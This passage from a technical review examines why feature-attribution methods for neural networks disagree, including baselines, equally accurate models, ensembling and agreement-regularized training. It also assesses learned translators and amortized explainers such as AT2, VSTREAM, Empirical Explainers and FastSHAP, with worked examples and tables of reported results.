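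Koenen and Wright's main simulations tested the methods against known effects. Each dataset had 12 independent features with additive effects. They trained 200 networks per setting and correlated each feature's scores with its true effects over 1,000 test inputs. They varied the shape of the effects and how they prepared the data. For example, they left numerical features unchanged, standardized them to mean 0 and variance 1, or divided them by their largest absolute value.

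The gradient and SmoothGrad failed for every type of effect, and for categorical features their correlations were sometimes negative. Failure is unavoidable for a linear effect, because the correct gradient is the same for every input and the scores vary only through errors in the network's fit. Gradient × input did well on linear effects but worse on nonlinear ones, especially without standardization. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also did worse with a zero baseline when the data were not centered on zero, but they closely matched the Shapley-based methods when the baseline was the feature means.

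In further simulations with weak, medium and strong effects, the reference-based and Shapley-based methods again tracked the true effects, and the Shapley-based methods did somewhat better on the weaker effects. Standard SHAP gave similar results. Methods from different families therefore agreed when they measured contribution against a similar baseline.

The methods ranked differently when the task was to find which features matter at all. Koenen and Wright generated 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether those ten received the largest absolute scores for each input. The gradient, which had failed before, was almost perfect for linear effects and categorical features. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the mean baseline had significant weaknesses, although their scores had correlated with the true effects nearly as well as those of the Shapley-based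 methods. An important feature that equals its baseline value contributes zero, but its gradient is still large.

Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. Their data could hardly have revealed another cause, because additive effects leave no interactions for the methods to divide differently, and correlations ignore any difference in scale or constant shift. They acknowledge that they left out interactions and correlated features and used only fully connected networks. Their conclusion does not extend to transformers. On DistilBERT, Neely and colleagues used the same padding token as the baseline for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and the two methods still had an average $\tau$ between 0.05 and 0.22 across the five datasets.

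The same method can also give different explanations when its baseline, the values used to replace input features, changes. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats the choice of these values as a separate source of disagreement. It also warns that two explanations can agree closely and both be wrong.

### Agreement across equally accurate models

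Most agreement studies use one or a few models per dataset, so their results may not hold for other models. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) tested this on many models per task in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. The Rashomon effect is the existence of models that solve the same task equally well but use different internal strategies. The researchers trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 BiLSTMs on news articles, varying only the random starting weights, and kept the models within 5 percent of the best accuracy.

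For each model, they ranked the ten possible pairs of five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME) from most to least agreement. They then used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare the rankings from different models:

| Measure of agreement | News articles | Dry Bean | Breast Cancer | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of top features | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
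| Overlap with matching signs | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

When pairs of methods were ranked by how much their top features overlapped, the ranking was only moderately stable. The true stability is probably lower, because Müller and colleagues averaged only the statistically significant correlations, which with ten pairs excludes every value between about −0.5 and 0.5. No single pair disagreed most on every dataset and measure.

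Euclidean distance gave more stable rankings, partly because it depends on the size of the scores. Müller and colleagues computed gradients of the output probabilities, which kept the gradient methods' scores small, while LIME and KernelSHAP could give large ones. Two lists of small scores are close in Euclidean distance even if they rank the features differently. The gradient and integrated gradients were the second-closest pair by Euclidean distance on all three tabular datasets, but on two of those datasets they were typically the furthest apart of all ten pairs by top-feature overlap.

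Sampling noise can make methods seem to disagree more than they do. On the news articles, the average distance between two KernelSHAP runs for the same prediction was 6.4 million with 100 samples, which is too few for a stable fit, and 1.7 with 150. The default in a popular software library is 25 samples. Müller and colleagues used 300 for the agreement experiments and recommend checking the number separately for each model.

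Retraining can also change a single method's explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes this from disagreement between methods, and compares SHAP values across models that make the same predictions.

### Combining methods that disagree

One response to disagreement is to combine several explanations into one. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) tested when this helps. They ran ten methods from both families on ImageNet and three medical image datasets, ranked each image's patches by score, and merged the rankings with voting rules. The Borda count, for example, gives each patch points for its position in every ranking and adds them up.

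These voting rules assume that every ranking $\pi$ is a noisy copy of one true ranking $\pi^*$, with large errors less likely than small ones:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\big(-\gamma \, d(\pi, \pi^*)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two rankings and $\gamma$ determines how quickly the probability falls. The true ranking is unknown, so Xu and colleagues used the combined ranking instead. They checked whether the individual rankings' distances from the combined ranking followed this pattern, and kept only a top group of explanations that passed a statistical test.

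The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-18 classifiers after masking the 20 patches that each explanation ranked highest. A lower value is better, because it means that the explanation found patches the model needed:

| Explanation | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Borda count, all ten | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda count, filtered | 0.31 | 0.49 |

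Combining all the methods often did worse than the best single method, while the filtered combinations did better under all four voting rules. But on ImageNet, the best single method still did better on a related measure of how masking affects the model's predictions. The filter also drops some methods, so part of the gain may come from removing weak explanations rather than from satisfying the noise assumption. Xu and colleagues found that a second assumption, that the rankings are independent, made no meaningful difference.

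The noise assumption is implausible for methods that measure different quantities. A gradient, for example, is not a noisy estimate of a contribution, so averaging the two would estimate neither. Voting also produces a new explanation rather than recovering the scores of any particular target method.

### Training a model so that methods agree

Another response is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, introduced PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), which rewards a network during training if two attribution methods agree on its predictions. In effect, the network minimizes

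$$L = (1 - \lambda)\, L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \big[ \mu \, \rho + (1 - \mu)\, r \big]$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction error, $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation between the two attributions and $r$ is their Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of agreement, and $\mu$ divides it between the two correlations. The published formula has a plus sign before the correlations, which would reward disagreement, but the description makes the intention clear. Since ranks change in jumps and have no useful gradient, the method replaces them with a smooth approximation.

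Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models on three tabular datasets with six or seven features so that the gradient and integrated gradients would agree more. On California Housing, the share of feature pairs these two methods put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent on new inputs. Agreement also improved for methods that the training objective did not include. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which belong to different families, it rose from 56 to 79 percent.

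The cost in accuracy was small at the main setting, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.75$:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Trained for agreement | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| California Housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 73.3% |

The comparison with a linear model matters because anyone willing to accept the linear model's accuracy could use it instead and have a much simpler model to explain. PEAR did not always beat the linear model's accuracy. On California Housing, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and only the Pearson correlation, it fell short at 80.3 percent.

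Higher agreement could mean that the network has become simpler to explain, or that its explanations have become less informative. To test the second possibility, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one of these appeared among an explanation's top five. Random rankings would include one more than 98 percent of the time. If training for agreement made explanations meaningless, the random features should appear more often:

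| Dataset and method | Ordinary network | Trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, SmoothGrad | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| Electricity, LIME | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Electricity, SHAP | 16.0% | 9.5% |
| California Housing, LIME | 22.6% | 21.2% |
| California Housing, SHAP | 8.7% | 20.4% |

Across six methods and three datasets, the rate fell in 12 of 18 cases and rose in five, all on California Housing. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the training does not corrupt explanations. That is reasonable for the other two datasets, but the SHAP result on California Housing got substantially worse. The test also detects only one kind of failure. If a network led every method to rank the real features in the same order for every input, it would pass perfectly even though its explanations would contain little information about individual predictions. Measuring how much the rankings vary between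 inputs, before and after the training, would detect this problem.

Some evidence suggests that the networks became simpler. Schwarzschild and colleagues took flat slices through the input space and fitted a linear function to the network's output on each slice. The fit improved as $\lambda$ increased. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made networks similarly close to linear but barely improved agreement, so linearity alone does not explain the effect.

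Sensitivity and contribution can rank features differently even on a linear model, as in the investment example, which suggests why linearity is not enough for methods to agree. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe integrated gradients as the average gradient along the path, without multiplying by the distance from the baseline. That version measures sensitivity, as the gradient does. This would explain why the two agreed on 87 percent of feature pairs before any special training, even though Krishna and colleagues had found strong disagreement between the two methods.

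PEAR does not make existing explanations easier to convert, because it replaces the model and the new attributions describe a different network.

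## Trained models that predict one method's attributions from another's

When no formula converts one method's scores into another's, a model might still learn an approximate conversion from examples. Published tests of this idea are scarce, and it is hard to find any that train a model to turn already computed gradient attributions into perturbation attributions, or the reverse. The closest experiments use a transformer's attention weights to predict how its output changes when part of the input is missing.

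### From attention weights to ablation effects

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, and each head has its own weights for how much to draw on every earlier token. People often average these weights over all heads and use the result as an attribution. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn a coefficient for each head. Their method, AT2, gives a piece of text $u$ the score

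$$\text{score}(u) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, A_{\ell h}(u)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(u)$ is the total weight of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ on the tokens of $u$, averaged over the tokens of the model's response. The same coefficients $\theta$ apply to every text and every response.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran the language model 32 times on each, masking each input token with probability one half. They chose $\theta$ so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the original response. AT2 therefore learns without precomputed target attributions, but its implicit target is the Banzhaf values of the log-odds, up to a positive multiplier. If the scores for a response could take any values, these would give the best correlation over all subsets of tokens, because they are the coefficients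 of the best linear fit when all subsets count equally.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three language models, using four summarization and question-answering datasets and two reasoning datasets. To compute their main measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they removed random parts of the text, added up the attribution scores of the remaining parts, and calculated the Spearman correlation between these sums and the model's actual output. AT2 did about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each response with many ablations, which is essentially LIME. It also beat average attention on every model, by a wide margin on Phi-3.5-mini.

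Rescaling the average attention could not have closed that gap, because multiplying by a positive number leaves a rank correlation unchanged. The individual heads contain information that averaging discards. AT2 also beat the gradient, but that comparison used the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so it is weak evidence about how well a trained model could convert signed gradients.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason about images. Their method, VSTREAM, divides an image into 16 to 128 regions and predicts how much masking each region would lower the log-probability of a reasoning step. The table gives the average LDS over five types of task:

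| Scores | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.1V | MiMo-VL | Cosmos-Reason1 | Seconds per ten tokens (Qwen3-VL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.024 |

Random scores reach 0.3, probably because they are all positive, so their sum rises with the number of regions kept, as the model's confidence usually does. Average attention is only slightly better than random.

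AttnLRP, a gradient-family method, predicted the effects of masking as well as VSTREAM did, without any conversion. The benefit of training was speed, by a factor of about 100. AttnLRP also outperformed the plain gradient on all four models, which makes sense because masking a region measures its contribution, as AttnLRP does, while the gradient measures sensitivity. Neither study directly tested conversion between the families by using AttnLRP scores or gradients as the input to a trained map.

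The conversion from attention seems close to linear when the heads are kept separate. Kang and colleagues found that small neural networks were no more accurate than the linear map. The linear map's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.65 against the actual effects. The map reached more than 90 percent of its best LDS with 1,000 training examples and stopped improving at about 2,000.

Changing the type of input lowered the LDS more. On Qwen3-VL, a map trained on mathematics problems had an LDS of 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for one trained on documents. Random scores get 0.32 on documents, so the map trained on mathematics lost about 40 percent of the advantage over chance. Training on a mixture of tasks recovered this loss. AT2 was less sensitive to the type of input, and coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as task-specific ones.

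Kang and colleagues trained VSTREAM only on reasoning that ended in a correct answer. On reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, its accuracy dropped after about 20 percent of the steps. They interpret the drop as an early warning of failure. It could also have occurred because the attention patterns in that reasoning were absent from VSTREAM's training data. In that case, its explanations are least reliable when the reasoning is going wrong, which is when developers most need them.

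Neither study shows that a conversion can transfer to a new model. The coefficients are specific to one network's heads, so they have no meaning in a network with different heads.

### Training a translator from pairs

A more direct translator would be trained on pairs of finished attributions. Running both methods on the same $N$ predictions, for the same output and features, gives source attributions $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and target attributions $t_1, \dots, t_N$.

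The scores usually need rescaling before the fit. Dividing each feature's scores by their standard deviation over the training set keeps a few features with large scores from dominating the fit, and the user can reverse it afterward. Rescaling each explanation separately, for example so that its scores sum to 1, is riskier because it discards the size of the effects. If the method is complete, the user can usually restore that size from the known total of the scores.

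The simplest translator is a linear map, a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert t_n - W s_n - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where the second term discourages large entries in $W$. With 20 features, $W$ has 400 entries, which a few thousand pairs can determine. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels it would have over 22 billion. An image translator therefore has to work on patches or apply the same weights at every position, as a convolutional network does. A neural network can also learn conversions that no matrix can express, such as taking absolute values.

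The last step is to test the translator on held-out predictions, or on held-out models if it will be used on new models, and to run the control comparisons described earlier.

The model $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2$ shows what such a fit can learn. Let $G$ be gradient × input and $S$ the Shapley values with a zero baseline:

$$G = (x_1 + x_1 x_2, \; x_1 x_2), \qquad S = \left(x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} x_1 x_2, \; \tfrac{1}{2} x_1 x_2\right)$$

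Two training inputs are enough here. At (1, 1), $G$ is (2, 1) and $S$ is (1.5, 0.5). At (1, 2), $G$ is (3, 2) and $S$ is (2, 1). If the map for the first feature is $S_1 = a G_1 + b G_2$, then $2a + b = 1.5$ and $3a + 2b = 2$, so $a = 1$ and $b = -1/2$. Repeating this for the second feature gives

$$S_1 = G_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} G_2, \qquad S_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} G_2$$

This map is exact for every input to $f$, so it would score perfectly in a test on new inputs. The fit worked because $G_2$ happens to equal the interaction $x_1 x_2$, half of which belongs to each feature. For the model $x_2 + x_1 x_2$, the interaction equals $G_1$ instead. At (1, 1), this model has $G = (1, 2)$, and the map returns (0, 1), but the Shapley values are (0.5, 1.5).

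A linear map of $G$ alone cannot fit both models, because they need different coefficients, but a small neural network trained on both could. For positive inputs, the interaction is always the smaller of the two scores, so subtracting half of it from each score gives the right answer for both models. But this rule fails for $x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction.

Side information helps more than a flexible network does. All these models output 0 at the baseline. If the translator also receives the output $y$ at the input, one linear rule covers the first four models in the table below:

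$$S_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(G_1 - G_2 + y), \qquad S_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(G_2 - G_1 + y)$$

This is the earlier two-feature conversion from occlusion scores, which equal gradient × input when a model is linear in each feature and the baseline is zero. The table compares the three translators at the input (1, 1):

| Model | $G$ | $y$ | Shapley values | Map fitted to the first model | Smaller-score rule | Rule with output |
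|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1 x_2$ | (2, 1) | 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| $x_2 + x_1 x_2$ | (1, 2) | 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| $x_1 x_2$ | (1, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $x_1^2 x_2$ | (2, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

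Fitting to the first model alone could not recover the rule with output, however many inputs were used. In that model $y$ always equals $G_1$, so the data can't determine which of the two should get the coefficient. In the second model $y$ equals $G_2$, so training on both models leaves only one solution. A translator meant for new models must therefore be trained on a variety of models, because adding more predictions from the same model doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Even then, the rule holds only for two-feature models that are linear in each feature, as the last row shows.

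### Predicting attributions from the input

In several studies, researchers trained a network to predict a method's attributions from the input, without using another method's scores. In *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021) trained networks to predict integrated gradients for two text classifiers and Shapley values for two others. They computed the target integrated gradients from 20 or 25 points on the path from the baseline to the input, and the target Shapley values from 20 random orderings of the features.

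Each Empirical Explainer begins as a copy of the classifier. Schwarzenberg and colleagues replaced the final layer with one that outputs a score for every token, then trained each explainer on between about 25,000 and 108,000 texts to minimize the squared error between its scores and the target attributions. Starting from the classifier's weights gives the explainer some information about the classifier as well as the text.

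To judge the accuracy, Schwarzenberg and colleagues ran the target method itself with fewer samples and found how many it needed to come closer to the full attributions than the Empirical Explainer did:

| Classifier | Task | Target | Samples in the target | Samples needed to beat the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Movie-review sentiment | Integrated gradients | 20 | More than 5 |
| RoBERTa | News topics | Integrated gradients | 25 | 18 |
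| XLNet | Whether one sentence follows from another | Shapley values | 20 | 11 |
| ELECTRA | Paraphrase detection | Shapley values | 20 | More than 19 |

Comparing a trained predictor with a less thorough run of the slow method is a demanding test, since such a run is often the alternative to using a predictor. The result was weakest for BERT because integrated gradients converged quickly on that model.

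The Empirical Explainer's errors look as if it had learned which words usually matter. In one positive movie review, it gave "tormented" a strongly negative score, although integrated gradients gave the word little weight. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that general patterns from the training data sometimes override the particular text. They propose giving the predictor the gradient as an additional input, so that it would translate gradients into integrated gradients or Shapley values. Comparing this version with the original would show how much the gradient helps. Computing the gradient would take one extra pass through the classifier per explanation.

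### Learning from noisy targets or none

The ELECTRA result is less surprising than it looks, because the Shapley targets are themselves noisy. Suppose that a single random order gives a score with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the predictor's squared error against the exact Shapley value is $b^2$. If the runs are independent, the expected squared differences from a 20-order target are

$$\text{run with } s \text{ orders: } \; \frac{\sigma^2}{s} + \frac{\sigma^2}{20}, \qquad \text{predictor: } \; b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{20}$$

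The predictor is closer to the target whenever $b^2 < \sigma^2/s$. By this reasoning, the XLNet predictor was about as accurate as an estimate from ten orders. The ELECTRA predictor was more accurate than an estimate from 19 orders, so it may have been more accurate than the targets it learned from.

Stochastic amortization exploits this effect on purpose. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as a general framework, due to Covert, Kim and others, for learning to attribute from noisy attributions. If the noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero for every input, then

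$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(x) - (t + \varepsilon) \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(x) - t \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2$$

and the last term does not depend on the predictor $T$. The predictor that minimizes the error on noisy targets therefore also minimizes it on exact ones. For the cost of 20 random orders on each of 5,000 inputs, one can use a single order on each of 100,000 inputs and cover far more cases.

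The same argument holds for a translator, with the source attribution in place of $x$. Training doesn't remove systematic errors, so a translator trained to predict LIME scores would also learn the shrinkage from LIME's penalty. Noise in the source scores lowers the fitted slope. If the correct conversion doubles a score, but half of the variance in the source scores is noise, least squares finds a slope of 1. This slope is best for equally noisy sources but too small if someone later runs the source method with more samples.

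Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid target attributions altogether. They train a network $\phi(x)$ to satisfy the regression that defines Shapley values, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{x, S} \Big( v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x) \Big)^2$$

over many inputs $x$ and random feature sets $S$. The Shapley kernel determines how often each set appears. Each training step draws an input and a few sets, predicts the scores, compares their sums with the model's outputs and adjusts the network. KernelSHAP solves the same regression separately for each prediction. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the minimum is the exact Shapley values, provided that the scores add up to the right total.

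FastSHAP makes its scores sum to the change in the model's output by spreading any shortfall equally over the features. If the network predicts (3, 2, 1) and the output rose by 9, each score increases by 1, giving (4, 3, 2). This correction removes the average error, so it can only bring the estimates closer to the true values overall. If the true values are (4.5, 3, 1.5), the total squared error falls from 3.5 to 0.5. Any translator whose target method is complete could use the same correction.

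On three tabular datasets with 12, 60 and 96 features, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy. The reduction in evaluations is less impressive for the smallest dataset, since 12 features have only 4,096 subsets and evaluating all of them gives exact values. On a fourth dataset, Jethani and colleagues tried three ways of filling in absent features, and FastSHAP stayed accurate with all of them.

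FastSHAP trains a network to predict Shapley values from the raw input, not from another method's attributions. The same loss could train a network to convert attributions if its input were gradients instead. AT2 already works in much this way. Its input is attention weights, and its loss weights all feature sets equally, so its implicit target is the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value.

### Which attributions are easiest to learn

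*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* compares how well one kind of network can learn the attributions of eight methods. Six are gradient methods, one is attention, and one is Value Zeroing, a perturbation method that removes a token's contribution inside the attention layers. The explained models translate German, French and Arabic into English, so each attribution is a table that scores every source token's influence on every token of the translation.

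The network, called the Attributor, is a small transformer with three encoder layers and three decoder layers. It receives the source sentence and its translation, and predicts how each translated token's attribution is divided among the source tokens. Training converts the scores for each translated token into proportions that add up to 1, so the Attributor doesn't learn their overall size or their signs. The main test measures how many of the three highest-scoring source tokens it identifies.

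Attention was the easiest method to reproduce. For mBART, one of the two translation models, this result is uninformative because the model's attention put the most weight on the last source token almost regardless of the translated token. A predictor that always chose that token would also have done well.

The study also tested whether easily learned attributions are more useful. It inserted each method's scores into the attention layers of a new translation model and measured how closely the new model reproduced the original's translations. For German, the BLEU score, which measures similarity by counting shared word sequences, was 54.6 without attributions. It rose to 75.4 with attention, 74.2 with Value Zeroing, 70.0 with the best gradient method and 59.7 with GradientShap, the worst. Value Zeroing, a perturbation method, came much closer to attention than most gradient methods did.

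Across the eight methods, the Attributor's top-three accuracy correlated with BLEU at 0.88 to 0.97 when the new model learned from human translations. But with only eight data points, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.98. The experiment also favors scores that resemble attention, because it inserts them into attention layers.

A second measure of the Attributor's accuracy, which compares the whole distribution of scores, was only weakly related to BLEU. Value Zeroing scored poorly on this measure but still produced some of the largest gains. A model that converts one method's attributions into another's could similarly get the few important tokens right despite a high overall error.

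The Attributor receives only the two sentences, so these results don't show that one method's attributions help predict another's. To test this, one could add the gradient attribution as an input, keep Value Zeroing as the target, and see whether top-three accuracy improves, using the original Attributor as the input-only control.

### Merging explanations

Some systems take several methods' attributions as input but return a consensus instead of one chosen method's attributions. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) describes one that needs no neural network. It converts each method's scores into ranks and averages them, giving more weight to methods that align with the others. As with the voting rules described earlier, the result is a new explanation, and ranking discards the scores' sizes.

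The way AGREE measures alignment is more relevant to conversion than its output is. To compare method A with method B on one prediction, it finds the inputs whose rankings under A are most similar, such as the five nearest. It then checks whether their rankings under B are also similar. The score is a weighted average

$$\text{align}(A, B) = \frac{\sum_i (1 - D_i^A)\, q_i^B}{\sum_i (1 - D_i^A)}$$

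where $D_i^A$ is the distance to neighbor $i$ under A, and $q_i^B$ is its closeness under B, from 0 for the farthest input to 1 for the nearest.

The score measures whether inputs with similar rankings under A also have similar rankings under B, which is an approximate version of the earlier condition for an exact translator. Pirie and colleagues treat it as a measure of agreement, but it can be high even when the two methods disagree completely. If B always ranked the features in the reverse order of A, the distances between inputs would be the same under both methods, and B would align with A as well as A does with itself.

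Anyone planning to train a translator could first check whether predictions with similar source attributions also have similar target attributions, using scores instead of ranks. If nearly identical sources have very different targets, no translator that receives only the source attributions can be accurate. The check gives a separate result for each direction. It should find close alignment from gradients to saliency maps, but less from saliency maps to gradients, because saliency maps discard signs. It requires enough data for near neighbors to exist, which becomes difficult with many features.

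### When a translator is worth training

Let $c_t$ be the cost of computing one target attribution directly, $c_s$ the cost of the source attribution and $c_T$ the cost of running the translator. If training uses $N$ target attributions and the fitting itself costs $F$, the translator saves computation once the number of new explanations exceeds

$$n = \frac{N c_t + F}{c_t - c_s - c_T}$$

If the source attributions are already stored, $c_s$ is zero. If the denominator is zero or negative, the translator never saves compute. For example, converting integrated gradients into plain gradients is pointless for anyone who has the model, since computing a gradient takes only one pass.

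When training requires new targets of full quality, $n$ is always larger than $N$. The running times that Schwarzenberg and colleagues report make this concrete:

| Classifier | Direct method, test set | Empirical Explainer, test set | Computing training targets | Fitting | Break-even, in explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.3 hours | 7.2 minutes | 6.4 hours | Under 4 hours | About 36,000 |
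| XLNet | 48.4 hours | 2.1 minutes | Over 600 hours | Under 7 hours | About 125,000 |
| RoBERTa | Over 2.2 hours | 3.3 minutes | Over 31 hours | Under 2.3 hours | About 115,000 |
| ELECTRA | Over 18 hours | 2.3 minutes | Over 126 hours | Under 1 hour | About 57,000 |

The break-even figures are rough, because the hardware varied and only the Empirical Explainers processed texts in batches. Schwarzenberg and colleagues write that continuous use quickly makes up for the training, but they count only the fitting and not the computation of the target attributions. That is reasonable if the target attributions already exist, as they do in collections like Thermostat. The break-even point then falls to between about 450 and 14,000 explanations.

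Training signals that take less compute to produce also lower the break-even point. Training AT2 took 64,000 passes through the language model. Fitting a separate model for each response instead takes at least 32 passes per response, so AT2 breaks even after about 2,000 responses, or after 250 if each separate fit needs 256 passes. Once trained, AT2 computes each attribution in less than half the time of a single pass. VSTREAM took about 4.5 hours to train on one GPU and saves about a quarter of a second per token compared with AttnLRP. It would break even after roughly 63,000 tokens, which a few dozen long reasoning traces can contain.

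By these calculations, a translator is most worthwhile when the target method is slow and the model stays in use for a long time. A team that retrains its model every week would have to retrain the translator too, or show that the old one still works. For decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values quickly, so a translator would save little time. Schwarzenberg and colleagues also advise against learned explanations in critical cases where the explanation must have guaranteed properties, because a predictor's accuracy on new data isn't guaranteed.

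A translator can help when the model is no longer available. Suppose a bank has retired a credit model but kept 50,000 gradient × input explanations, along with SHAP values for 2,000 of the same applicants. A translator trained on those 2,000 pairs could estimate SHAP values for the other 48,000, and the bank could hold back a few hundred pairs to measure the error. Without any pairs from the retired model, the bank would have to train the translator on other models and could not measure its error on the retired one. Even a translator that was perfect on the other models could be wrong on the retired model, just as the map for $x_1 + x_1 x_2$ was wrong on $x_2 + x_1 x_2$.
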